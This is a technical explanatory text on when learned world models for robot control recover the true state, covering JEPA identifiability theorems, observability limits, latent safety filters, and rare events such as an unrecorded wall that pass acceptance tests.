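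A learning method may return a single equation even when the data allow many, because it is designed to favour simple formulas or small parameter values. Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, analyse methods that add a neural network to a partly known physical law. With complete, noise-free measurements, the learned model is unique and correct at the states covered by the data. Elsewhere, it depends on which models the method is designed to favour. For the weight on the spring, a method that favours short formulas would select v′ = −x, which is right, but it would return the same formula if the real system contained the extra term, because the records would be the same.

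## A world model learned from images and actions

In the earlier examples, somebody had already decided what to measure, such as a temperature or an angle. A robot with a camera receives only pixels. Its world model has to turn each image into a short list of numbers that can serve as the state, and learn from the same data how actions change those numbers.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, learns a world model from images and actions using two neural networks. The encoder turns the image at time t into a latent state y(t). The predictor takes y(t) and the action a(t) and estimates the next latent state. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between this estimate and the encoder's output for the next image. Since neither network has to reconstruct the image, the latent state can leave out details such as the pattern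 of a carpet.

On its own, this objective has a useless solution in which the encoder returns the same numbers for every image and the predictor is never wrong. LeWorldModel, a JEPA for visual control described in *JEPA-x* (2026), therefore adds a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that without the penalty, the prediction error falls by a factor of about ten thousand, but planning with the model succeeds less often on every task. A low prediction error is weak evidence of a good model here because training also sets the scale on which the error is measured.

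### Why images do not fix the coordinates

Suppose that a scene's state consists of two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, and that a camera turns them into images through an unknown invertible function g, so each image determines the state. An encoder with two independent outputs has not necessarily found z₁ and z₂. Georges Darmois showed in 1952 that almost any function of the images can serve as the first output, because there is always a second function independent of it. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains this construction. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if g can be any function.

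Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and a swirl rotates each point about the origin by 180 degrees times its distance from the origin. The point (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0), and (2, 0) makes a full turn and stays where it is. The Gaussian cloud is round, so the swirl doesn't change its distribution. An engineer therefore can't use separate images to tell an encoder that returns the true coordinates from one that returns the swirled ones. If the safety specification forbids values of z₁ above 0.8, the state (1, 0) violates it, but the second encoder returns −1 as the first coordinate, which is within the limit. The engineer lacks a whole function here, not just one number as with the sensor of unknown scale.

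Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning the separate factors behind unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. In their experiments, they also found no apparent way to tell, without some labels, which models had separated the factors well.

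### What successive images add

The order of the images can supply the missing information. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a JEPA without actions or a predictor. Training makes the latent states of successive images as similar as possible while keeping their distribution standard Gaussian. In the world they assume, each state variable is standard Gaussian and changes according to

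z(t+1) = ρ·z(t) + √(1 − ρ²)·η(t),

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. They prove that the encoder reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when its output is Q·z for some orthogonal matrix Q, which means a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof compares how strongly different features correlate between successive images. If ρ = 0.9, the correlation for z is 0.9. The feature (z² − 1)/√2 also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its correlation is only 0.81, and the corresponding cubic feature has a correlation of 0.73. Any nonlinear feature contains some of these less correlated components, so a nonlinear change of coordinates always increases the loss. This excludes the swirl, even though the swirl leaves the distribution unchanged.

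Small departures from the optimum cause small errors. For example, when ρ = 0.9 and the latent states have exactly the required covariance, a loss 0.018 above its minimum means that the mean squared error of the recovered state is at most 0.11. But Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and an unchanging distribution, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution.

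The remaining rotation Q does not affect a planner whose costs depend only on distances, such as the distance to a goal. A safety specification usually depends on a particular direction, so the engineer needs to know Q. If recovery is exact, she can calculate Q from as many labelled images as there are state variables, provided the labelled states are linearly independent.

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. The two joint angles are the state, and the encoder sees 64-by-64-pixel images. For one group of encoders, the researchers drew pairs of successive angles from the Gaussian process above and rendered them as images. For the other, they took the pairs from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm. They trained each encoder on 100,000 pairs.

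With Gaussian sampling and ρ of at least 0.9, a linear function of the true angles explained 95% of the variance of the learned coordinates. With the policy's data, it explained at most half, whatever the time between the two pictures. In the other direction, a linear function of the learned coordinates gave essentially no information about the wrist angle when the pictures were consecutive frames. When they were eight frames apart, the best case, it explained about 80% of the variance of each angle.

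The experiment does not show which feature of the policy's data was responsible. The angles were not Gaussian, the two joints lost their correlation at different speeds, and some shoulder angles lay more than half a turn from zero, where a picture looks the same as for an angle one full turn away. Klindt and colleagues also scored every encoder on Gaussian poses, which may have disadvantaged those trained on the policy's data. For the Gaussian data, they chose both angles of each pair by formula rather than recording them from a moving arm. They suggest exploring with something close to a random walk in all directions, which could violate the safety specification on a real robot.

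### Two margins for a model with actions

LeWorldModel and similar systems do have a predictor. Klindt and colleagues found that adding one hardly changed how well the encoder recovered the state, but they could not prove it, because a flexible predictor might compensate for a distorted encoder. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove that this does not happen at the optimum in a linear Gaussian world, as long as the data pass a test. They also include actions. Their world is

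z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·a(t) + ξ(t),  x(t) = g(z(t)),

where ξ is Gaussian noise and g is an unknown invertible function that produces the observation x. The state is standard Gaussian at every step, and the behaviour policy produces actions that are jointly Gaussian with the state. The encoder's output must be exactly standard Gaussian.

The encoder test uses the covariance matrix of A·z + B·a, the part of the next state that is predictable from the present state and action. The matrix's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and give the predictable share of the variance in each direction. To pass, the representation margin, which is the smallest eigenvalue minus the square of the largest, must be positive. For example, eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.5 pass with a margin of 0.5 − 0.6² = 0.14, while 0.9 and 0.5 fail with a margin of 0.5 − 0.9² = −0.31.

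To see why the square matters, suppose that z₁ and z₂ evolve separately and the encoder can keep two features. The lowest possible loss is 2 minus the predictable variance of the two features. If a share λ of the variance of z₁ is predictable, then a share λ² of the variance of (z₁² − 1)/√2 is predictable.

| Predictable shares of z₁ and z₂ | Loss when keeping z₁ and z₂ | Loss when keeping z₁ and (z₁² − 1)/√2 |
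|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

In the second world, an encoder gets a lower loss by storing z₁ twice, once after a nonlinear transformation, than by storing z₂. Such an encoder would be dangerous if the specification were about z₂. The exact constraint rules it out because the transformed feature is not Gaussian, so a negative margin means only that the proof does not apply. But real training enforces the constraint only approximately, so it may not rule out this encoder.

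The test for the predictor uses the difference between each action and the behaviour policy's average action in that state. The action-excitation margin is the variance of this difference in the direction where it varies least. For the heater under fixed feedback, the difference is always zero, so the margin is zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if both margins are positive, every encoder-predictor pair with the lowest possible loss recovers the state and the average effect of actions, up to a shared rotation Q. For every state z and action a, the encoder returns Q·z and the predictor returns Q·(A·z + B·a).

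The proof starts from the fact that the conditional mean is the best predictor under squared error, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the predictable variance of the encoder's outputs. Zhang and colleagues split these outputs into a linear part and parts of higher degree. In the higher-degree parts, the predictable fraction of the variance is at most the square of the largest eigenvalue. When the margin is positive, giving these parts any variance therefore lowers the total predictable variance, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian constraint then forces the linear map to be a rotation or reflection, and substituting it into the dynamics gives the predictor. With a positive action-excitation margin, the data eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination of state and action, so a continuous predictor that is right on all of the data must be right everywhere.

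This last step depends heavily on having unlimited data. If the actions scatter around the policy's average with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action at least one unit from the average has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. A predictor known to be linear could extrapolate to such an action from smaller deviations, but a neural network might not.

The second theorem covers training that stops short of the optimum. If the encoder raises the loss by Δ above its minimum, the mean squared error of the recovered state is at most a constant times Δ divided by the representation margin. The error of the predicted transitions has a similar bound, plus a term for the predictor's own error. Zhang and colleagues do not give the constant, so an engineer can't use the theorem to calculate an error bound for a particular model. Both bounds also apply to error averaged over the behaviour policy's actions,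 but a planner or verifier has to consider other actions.

### How a small training error hides a large one

Zhang and colleagues' third theorem shows how wrong a model can be about a counterfactual action, meaning an action other than the one the behaviour policy would have taken. In a simple example, the action is a single number, and the policy follows a fixed rule plus exploration noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. A flawed model predicts the correct value plus 0.5 times the difference between the actual action and the rule's action. On the recorded data, this difference is typically 0.1, so the model's error is about 0.05 and its mean squared error is 0.0025. If the actions instead scatter around the rule with a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared error rises to 0.25, which is 100 times its value on the training data.

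In general, the factor in this construction is one divided by the action-excitation margin. Here the margin is σ², so the factor is 25 when σ = 0.2. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The factor is also not an upper limit, because a nonlinear predictor can be accurate close to the rule and wrong by any amount further away.

The engineer would hardly notice the extra training error of 0.0025. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on exploration noise, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.8 to 0.9 because the noise ξ is unpredictable, so the extra error would raise the loss by about 0.3%.

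If σ = 0, the action is always K·z for some matrix K. As with the heater, the data then determine only the closed-loop behaviour, A + B·K, not A and B separately. The data also do not determine the effect of any action that never occurs in them. *MA-JEPA* (2026) proves that a similar Gaussian model eventually learns the effects of every action in the data, but its estimate for an unobserved action is an arbitrary fixed distribution.

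Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions with two-dimensional states, actions and observations. They used four nonlinear observation maps, including a swirl and a parabolic distortion, in place of a camera. For each map and setting, they trained the networks five times on 100,000 transitions.

The first experiment used fully random actions and varied the smaller eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.6. The errors in both the state and the transitions shrank as the eigenvalue grew. These errors changed smoothly where the representation margin passed zero, so although passing the test is sufficient for recovery, the threshold is evidently not a sharp boundary.

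In the second, they varied σ from 0 to 1. Without exploration noise, the models remained accurate on the policy's own actions but made large errors on others, and the separate estimates of A and B were wrong. More noise improved the predictions and the estimates. The overall distribution of actions was the same at every σ, so a histogram of the recorded actions would not have revealed the problem. An engineer has to look at how much the actions vary within a given state, which she could estimate by predicting the actions from the learned state and measuring the remaining variance.

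They also had a planner choose, from 210 sequences of six actions, the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal, and then ran that sequence in the true system without noise. When the exploration noise σ was small, the average distance from the goal was large, and the set of endpoints that the model predicted differed visibly from the true set. When the actions varied enough, the average distance almost vanished. A verifier that computed reachable sets from a model trained with little exploration noise would get them wrong in the same way.

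Investigators of an accident may ask the narrower question of what would have happened under a different action with the same gust of wind. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even unlimited records are not enough to answer this without further assumptions. Suppose that one action leads to an outcome U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the other leads to either U or 1 − U. Both possibilities give the same distribution for each action. But if the first action led to 0.9, the second would have led to 0.9 if its outcome is U, and to 0.1 if its outcome is 1 − U. In Zhang and colleagues' world, the noise is additive, so switching from action a to a′ moves every outcome by B·(a′ − a). A correct B is therefore enough to answer the narrower question too. A safety proof about the future usually needs only the distribution for each action.

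### Separating the variables

A rotated state may mix several physical quantities in each coordinate. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned coordinate mixes the two objects' positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife.

*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that sufficiently varied actions can separate the variables without any labels. Its method, A-JEPA, recovers the variables up to their order and an invertible change of scale for each one. If that change is continuous, a limit on the cup's position corresponds to a limit on a single learned coordinate, which an engineer could find with a few labelled images. The theorem allows nonlinear dynamics and does not require Gaussian states, but the noise must act on each variable independently.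 For d variables, it also requires 2d + 1 actions that change the transitions in sufficiently different ways.

In the Gaussian version of A-JEPA, the actions must affect the size of the noise as well as the average next state. Zhang and colleagues' world doesn't meet this condition because its actions only shift the average next state by B·a. More exploration in that world improves the estimate of B but never removes the rotation.

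In simulations, Liu and colleagues measured the average rank correlation between each true variable and its matching learned coordinate. It rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. In another test, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as they hid more of the observation. They also showed that a model can retain the state without separating its variables. In one visual control task, a decoder reconstructed 98.9% of the state's variance from the coordinates of an earlier JEPA, but the rank correlation was only 0.485.

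Zheng and colleagues remove the rotation without relying on actions. They assume no two state variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and look for the rotation that gives the fewest dependencies. This assumption can fail for raw pixels. If the cup and the knife can each be anywhere in the picture, each can affect every pixel.

### From the theorems to working models

These recovery theorems assume that each observation determines the complete state. A single picture of a moving arm shows its angles but not its speeds, so the Reacher experiment counted only the angles as the state. The theorems also assume unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible loss, or comes within a known distance of it. The theorems by Klindt and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues also require Gaussian states, and Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from observations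 alone whether real states are Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues' theorem recovers only the average next state, but a bound on the probability of a violation also depends on the noise. None of these papers shows that a deployed world model satisfies the conditions, so a verifier can't cite them as evidence that such a model is correct.

Tests on larger models show the kind of failure the theory describes. Min and colleagues restored a simulator to the same starting state, ran 300 candidate action sequences, and compared a trained world model's ranking of the outcomes with the true ranking. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, the rank correlation was 0.46. When they replaced the predicted latent states with encoded images of the actual outcomes, the correlation rose to 0.98, so the predictor had lost information that the encoder preserved and the planner needed. Weak variation in the actions could explain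 this loss, but the test does not establish the cause. On a task with a cube, the correlation was close to zero even with the actual outcomes, so the fault there lay in the latent state or in how distance to the goal was measured.

Relying on the usual overall error can also lead developers to correct the wrong errors. Min and colleagues split the error of four other models into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part that differed between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the shared part. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AD-WM*, that models with lower prediction error on recorded actions did not consistently plan more successfully.

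Training can even make a predictor ignore the actions almost entirely. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, trained a model to match latent states computed from the recorded future. That future already contained the effects of the actions, and the model's action term shrank to about 3% of the size of the rest of the dynamics. When they trained on simulated outcomes of newly chosen actions instead, the action term became about as large as the rest. This remedy needs a simulator that correctly predicts the outcomes of those actions.

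Without one, the engineer has to try the actions on the real system. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which actions to try. The method generates plausible next states, infers an action that could lead to each, and executes the action for which the world model's prediction differs most from the proposed state. Across nine simulated tasks, it was twice as sample-efficient as existing methods. On a physical robot, the actions whose outcomes the model predicts worst may also be the ones that cause damage.

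## Hazards the sensors do not record

The theorems about image-based world models assume that each image determines the whole state. A colour camera above a stove records where a pan is but not how hot its contents are. If the safety specification is a temperature limit, the engineer has to ask whether a sequence of images reveals the temperature, even though no single image does.

### What a history of measurements can reveal

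A system is observable if its outputs over time determine its state. Ross, Drygala and colleagues (2025) apply this idea from control theory to world models in *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* They call two states indistinguishable if both lead to the same outputs at every measured time. Rudolf Kalman developed a test for linear systems x(t+1) = A·x(t) with n state variables and outputs y = C·x. Such a system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CA^(n−1) has rank n.

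For example, suppose a vehicle moves along a track at constant speed, so its position p and speed v obey p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t). With a position sensor, C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1), so the rank is two, and two readings are enough to calculate the speed. With a speedometer, C and CA are both (0, 1), so the rank is one, and the position can't be calculated from any number of readings. A model can still predict the speedometer readings perfectly, because they never change, so zero prediction error doesn't indicate how close the vehicle is to the end of the track.

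Ross and colleagues prove that if a system is observable, some function can predict its next output from a long enough history. They also prove that heat flow in a uniform material is not observable if the encoder averages blocks of pixels. Suppose four cells in a ring exchange heat equally with their neighbours, and two sensors each average a pair of adjacent cells. If the cells are 10 degrees above, below, above and below the target, both sensors read the target temperature. All four deviations shrink at the same rate, so the sensors never register the two hot cells. In experiments where the conductivity varied from place to place, such patterns generally did affect the sensor readings, and the learned models were much more accurate.

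The best-known result for nonlinear systems is Floris Takens's 1981 theorem. It concerns a system's attractor, the set of states the system stays in once it has settled. If the attractor has dimension d, then more than 2d successive readings of almost any single smooth measurement determine the state on the attractor (Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues, *Stabilizing Embedology*, 2016).

Suppose a point moves around a circle by a fixed angle between readings, and a sensor records only its horizontal position. One reading fits two locations, one above the centre and one below. A second reading usually shows which is right, but not if the point makes exactly half a turn between readings, because the second reading is then minus the first for both locations.

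*Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) gives a harder example, the three-variable Lorenz system, whose attractor has dimension about 2.05. Five readings of one variable determine the other two, so a learner can search the records for an earlier moment with nearly the same five readings. Finding a match ten times as close requires a record about 112 times as long.

### What Takens' theorem leaves out

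The theorem gives no error bound. If the point on the circle moves 179 degrees between readings, two exact readings still determine its position, but on a circle of radius 1, an error of 0.01 in either reading shifts the calculated vertical position by 0.57. Eftekhari and colleagues give conditions under which a history approximately preserves the distances between states, which limits the effect of noise. In highly unpredictable systems, longer histories soon stop helping. Yap and Rozell (2010), in *Stable Takens' Embeddings for Linear Dynamical Systems*, found similar limits for some combinations of linear system and sensor.

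The theorem's guarantee for "almost any measurement" also has exceptions that occur in practice. According to *Identification and Control of Symmetric Systems*, the theorem fails for most symmetric systems with a single output. In the Lorenz system, reversing the signs of x and y gives another valid trajectory with the same z, so a sensor that reads only z can't distinguish the two.

Takens also assumed that the system runs on its own, without noise, whereas a robot's actions influence its surroundings. Stark's *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* proves versions of his theorem for systems under outside influence, whether or not the engineer knows what that influence is. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) adds random influences. *Distance preservation in state-space methods for detecting causal interactions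 in dynamical systems* (2023) describes the typical case, in which one subsystem drives another and the sensor measures the driven one. The camera above the stove has the opposite problem because it measures the pan's height, which affects the temperature of the pan's contents but is hardly affected by it.

Even where Takens' theorem applies, the engineer still has to learn the map from readings to states. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) points out that the theorem does not specify the form of this map and assumes complete sampling of the possible states. A fault may push the system off its attractor, into states that the records don't cover.

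### A cooking robot without a thermometer

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested how safety controllers behave when the camera misses the hazard. The controllers, called latent safety filters, use a world model to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. When the estimate falls below a threshold, a fallback policy takes over from the robot's ordinary one. The estimate and the fallback policy both come from training on the world model's predictions, so an error in the model can corrupt both.

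Observations can be inadequate in two ways. There is an estimation gap when they don't show whether the present state is safe. There is a prediction gap when they don't show whether an action will lead to an unsafe state, even if that state would be obvious once it occurred. For example, a camera can record rice spilling from an opaque bottle but can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains any rice.

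The first test used a simulated vehicle that overheats if it stays on a hot plate. In the colour images, the damage became visible only after the vehicle had left the plate. A fallback policy trained with these images kept the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without visible signs of failure. With infrared images added, the policy drove the vehicle off the plate in time.

In the physical version, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The researchers recorded 180 runs under human control and used 140 of them for training. They labelled a state unsafe when the wax exceeded a set brightness in the infrared image.

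The study estimated observability as the mutual information between an image and its safety label, divided by the initial uncertainty about the label. The value ranges from 0, where the image gives no information about the label, to 1, where it fully determines the label. The probabilities assigned by a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output gave a lower bound on this value. For the wax, the bound was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for infrared.

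Classification accuracy can hide such a gap. In the simulation, the classifier was right 86% of the time with colour images and 98% with infrared, although the mutual information was 0.18 for colour and 0.91 for infrared. Accuracy is a poor guide when most states are safe. In one test, about 90% of the wax states were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have been about 90% accurate without using the images.

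The colour-only filter lifted the pan in only 3 of 20 trials because its world model tended to predict failure too often. When predicting 16 steps ahead, the model classified about 16% of safe outcomes as unsafe, compared with less than 1% for the model with infrared. In one recording, it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure. A fallback policy trained on such predictions learns to avoid lifting the pan, even though doing so would prevent overheating.

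With the infrared camera added, the filter consistently lifted the pan just before the limit. Kim and colleagues also tried giving the model only colour images as input while training it to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. This can't add information to a colour image, and the mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. But the model learned from sequences of images how lifting the pan affects the heat, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model still couldn't detect when the wax was close to the limit, so the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often too early. Twenty successes are also weak evidence for a safety claim, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

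For the bottle, the researchers added touch sensors to the gripper. They set each filter's threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method, so that it would accept at most 12% of the actions that cause a spill. To meet that limit, the camera-only filter had to block any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could allow anything below 24%. Calibration can make the camera-only filter block more actions, but the filter still can't distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

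### Objects that look alike

If a world model doesn't represent a hazard, either the recordings never contained the information or training discarded it. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulator, PokeWorld, to separate these causes. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change between episodes while its appearance stays the same. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed, drag determines how fast the object slows as it glides, and stiffness mainly affects the peak force on contact.

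The researchers first measured recovery, meaning how well a neural network could estimate each quantity from the recordings when it was trained with the correct answers. They then trained world models without those answers and measured readout, meaning how well a linear function of the frozen latent state could estimate the same quantities. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These are the scores for short recordings that include contact:

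| | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recovery from the recordings** | | | |
| Object's path in the images | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| The same, with finger motion and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Exact object state, with finger motion and touch | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| **Readout from the world model** | | | |
| Receives images, predicts latent states | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Receives all sensors, predicts latent states | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
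| Receives images, also predicts touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Receives all sensors, also predicts finger motion and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Stiffness could be recovered from the touch readings the second world model received, with a score of 0.78, but not at all from the model's latent state. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards predicting the average outcome, so encoding a quantity helps only if it changes that average. Stiffness hardly affects the object's motion but affects the peak force. When the model also had to predict touch, the latent state's stiffness score rose to 0.50. It fell back to zero when the researchers excluded moments of contact from the touch objective.

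The prediction horizon has a similar effect. Velocity barely affects the next image but greatly affects the one sixteen steps later. In one comparison, predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead instead of only one step raised the readout of velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

Drag was hard to recover for a different reason. These recordings rarely showed the object gliding freely, so even exact knowledge of the object's state gave a score of only 0.63. Images alone gave 0.99 in recordings of pure glides, so choosing better actions helped more than a perfect sensor.

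On recordings from a real robot arm, Tan and colleagues could read the current force from an untrained network's latent state with a score of 0.91. After the network was trained to predict only latent states, the score was below zero on new tasks, even though the network still received the force readings. When it was also trained to predict pose and force, the score was 0.88.

A low recovery score doesn't prove that the information is missing. The third world model received only images but still scored 0.43 for stiffness, so the images must have contained evidence of it. The network used to measure recovery missed this evidence, perhaps because it received only the object's path and not the whole image, which also shows the finger. Kim and colleagues' measure has the same limitation because it is a lower bound on the mutual information and can be far below the true value. To prove that a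 quantity is unobservable, the engineer needs an argument about the system itself, such as Kalman's rank test.

A high readout score doesn't prove that the model uses the information in its predictions. In one of Tan and colleagues' models, trained with extra physical targets, the readout recovered the drag on glides almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Another model had a much weaker readout, but its predicted distances fell with drag at almost exactly the right rate. A verifier calculates reachable sets from the predictions, so the engineer has to test the predictions directly.

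### A new sensor, a new experiment or a new objective

The engineer needs a new sensor if no available action would make the hidden quantity affect the measurements, as with the speedometer. Otherwise, a new experiment may be enough. Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, note that a heavy quadcopter can fly exactly like a lighter one with weaker motors. Suppose one weighs 1 kilogram and has a maximum thrust of 20 newtons, while the other weighs 2 kilograms and has a maximum thrust of 40 newtons. Both can produce 20 newtons per kilogram. Carrying a one-kilogram parcel, the first can produce only 10 newtons per kilogram, barely enough to overcome gravity, while the second can produce 13.3. A test flight with a known load would distinguish them, but more unloaded flights might not.

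Zhang, Zhang and Mueller generate many quadcopter models that fit the controller's latent state and use them to tune a controller and study its robustness. This sample of models is more informative than a single best guess, but it may omit the dangerous model.

If the information is in the recordings but not in the latent state, the engineer should change the training objective. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel on images of a robot in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* The correlation between the gripper's true orientation and the best estimate from the latent state was at most 0.11. They then trained the same architecture to estimate the robot's joint angles and pose as well, and the correlation rose to 0.98. The model still received only images as input, so the images already contained the orientation.

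Sometimes the predictor needs a new objective even though the latent state is adequate. Tan and colleagues kept one model's latent state fixed and trained new predictors for the effect of a push. When they trained a predictor on future latent states, its relative error was 0.34, and giving it the object's true mass, drag and stiffness reduced this only to 0.33. When they trained it directly on the difference the push made, the error fell to 0.19 without the true values. This training required the simulator to replay the same situation with and without the push, which a physical robot can rarely do exactly.

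An engineer who can't measure a hazard may still be able to bound it. Suppose the wax starts at no more than 50 degrees and the hot plate can't heat it by more than half a degree per second. If the robot always lifts the pan off the hot plate within a minute, the wax never exceeds 80 degrees. This proof requires a clock but no infrared camera, and it depends on both limits being correct.

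## Rare events missing from the data

Colour images would not have shown how hot the wax was, however many the camera took. Other hazards can be recorded but are missing from the data because they never happened during recording. A collision with a wall would be obvious in the records, but a learner that receives only runs without a collision has no evidence that the wall exists.

Such gaps matter for code world models, in which a large language model writes a program that computes the next state from the current state and action. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game and records of a few games played with random moves. They tested each program on every recorded move and returned the errors to the language model until the program reproduced them all or the budget ran out. A conventional search algorithm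 then used the program to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly.

A program can model an environment exactly, which a neural network rarely does. In one task in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), planning with an exact program scored 7.5, the same as planning in the real environment, while random actions scored 3.8. But testing a program on recorded transitions can't show that it is exact everywhere.

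### A cart and a wall

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, examines what this acceptance test establishes for continuous motion. The simplest example is a simulated cart with position x and velocity v. At each step a controller chooses a thrust a between −1 and 1, and the cart obeys

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1·(3·a(t) − 0.3·v(t))

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·v(t+1)

unless the new position would be at or beyond a wall. In that case the cart stops at the wall with velocity zero. The "blind" model has the same equations but no wall, so its predictions are exact until the moment of contact.

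The cart starts near position 0. It earns a small reward for each step to the left of −6. A larger reward is available to the right of 12, but the wall blocks the way. At every step, a planner uses the model to simulate about 200 sequences of 40 actions, executes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. With the true model, the planner drives left and earns 17.77 on average over 80 steps. With the blind model, it drives right, hits the wall and keeps pushing, because the model predicts that the cart will pass through. It earns 0.02 with the wall at position 8, and it hits the wall in all 20 episodes at each of seven wall positions.

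The blind model would also support a false safety proof. Suppose the cart carries a fragile load and must never lose more than one unit of speed in a single step. In the blind model, a cart that starts at rest never exceeds a speed of 10 and never loses more than 0.6 units of speed in one step, so a verifier would prove that the cart meets this specification. At full thrust from position 0, the real cart hits a wall at position 8 on the 26th step and loses 5.3 units of speed in that step.

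### The chance that every run misses the wall

The acceptance test uses runs with random actions. Let r be the probability that such a run touches the wall at least once. One run misses it with probability 1 − r. The runs are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and N runs all miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

For a 95% chance of at least one contact, this must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r). For small r, that is about 3/r. Aguilar Martín estimated r from 30,000 random runs for each wall position:

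| Wall position | Chance of contact per run, r | Chance that 40 runs all miss | Runs for a 95% chance of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3168 | 0.00002% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.0797 | 4% | 37 |
| 6 | 0.0439 | 17% | 67 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 63% | 262 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 91% | 1,247 |

The formula makes no assumption about how the steps within a run depend on each other. In a check with the wall at position 8, the blind model passed 66.7% of 300 simulated tests of 40 runs each. The formula, with a separate estimate of r, predicted 66.2%.

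Aguilar Martín reduced the permitted error on the same runs from 0.3 to a billionth, but the chance of detecting the blind model hardly changed, because that model makes no error away from the wall and usually a large one at the wall. The same kind of test rejected a model with twice the true drag in all 300 trials, although planning with that model didn't make the cart perform any worse.

The expected loss from using the blind model is the loss it causes multiplied by the probability that it passes. When the wall is close, the loss is almost total, but the test nearly always detects the error. When the wall is at position 10, the loss is still about 95% of the attainable reward, and the blind model passes nine times out of ten. This formula is exact for a fixed model. If a learner produces a different model from each sample, the engineer has to use the average loss among the models that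 pass instead.

### Why the missing rule cannot be learned

Suppose no recorded run touched the wall. The blind model and the true one then make identical predictions for every recorded state and action. A learner that scores models by their predictions at those points, whether it counts errors or computes likelihoods, must give both the same score. A model with the wall a little further away also gets that score. More computation or a better architecture can't change this, because nothing in the recorded data distinguishes the models.

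Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with several learning methods. Linear regression, trained on runs in which the cart never hit the wall, recovered the cart's equations almost to machine precision and passed the test with a tolerance of a billionth, but its model had no wall. Another method was designed to allow for a possible wall and had to find only its position. It found the exact position when the data included three contacts, but never when there were none.

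Prior knowledge can identify the correct program when several fit the data equally well, but only if that knowledge is right. When the written description mentioned the wall, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote a correct program in all 40 attempts. In a second simulation, a pendulum had a hard stop on one side only, but Anthropic's Claude wrote a program with a stop on each side, presumably because many real mechanisms are symmetric. This program also passed the test, because no recorded run had reached the extra stop.

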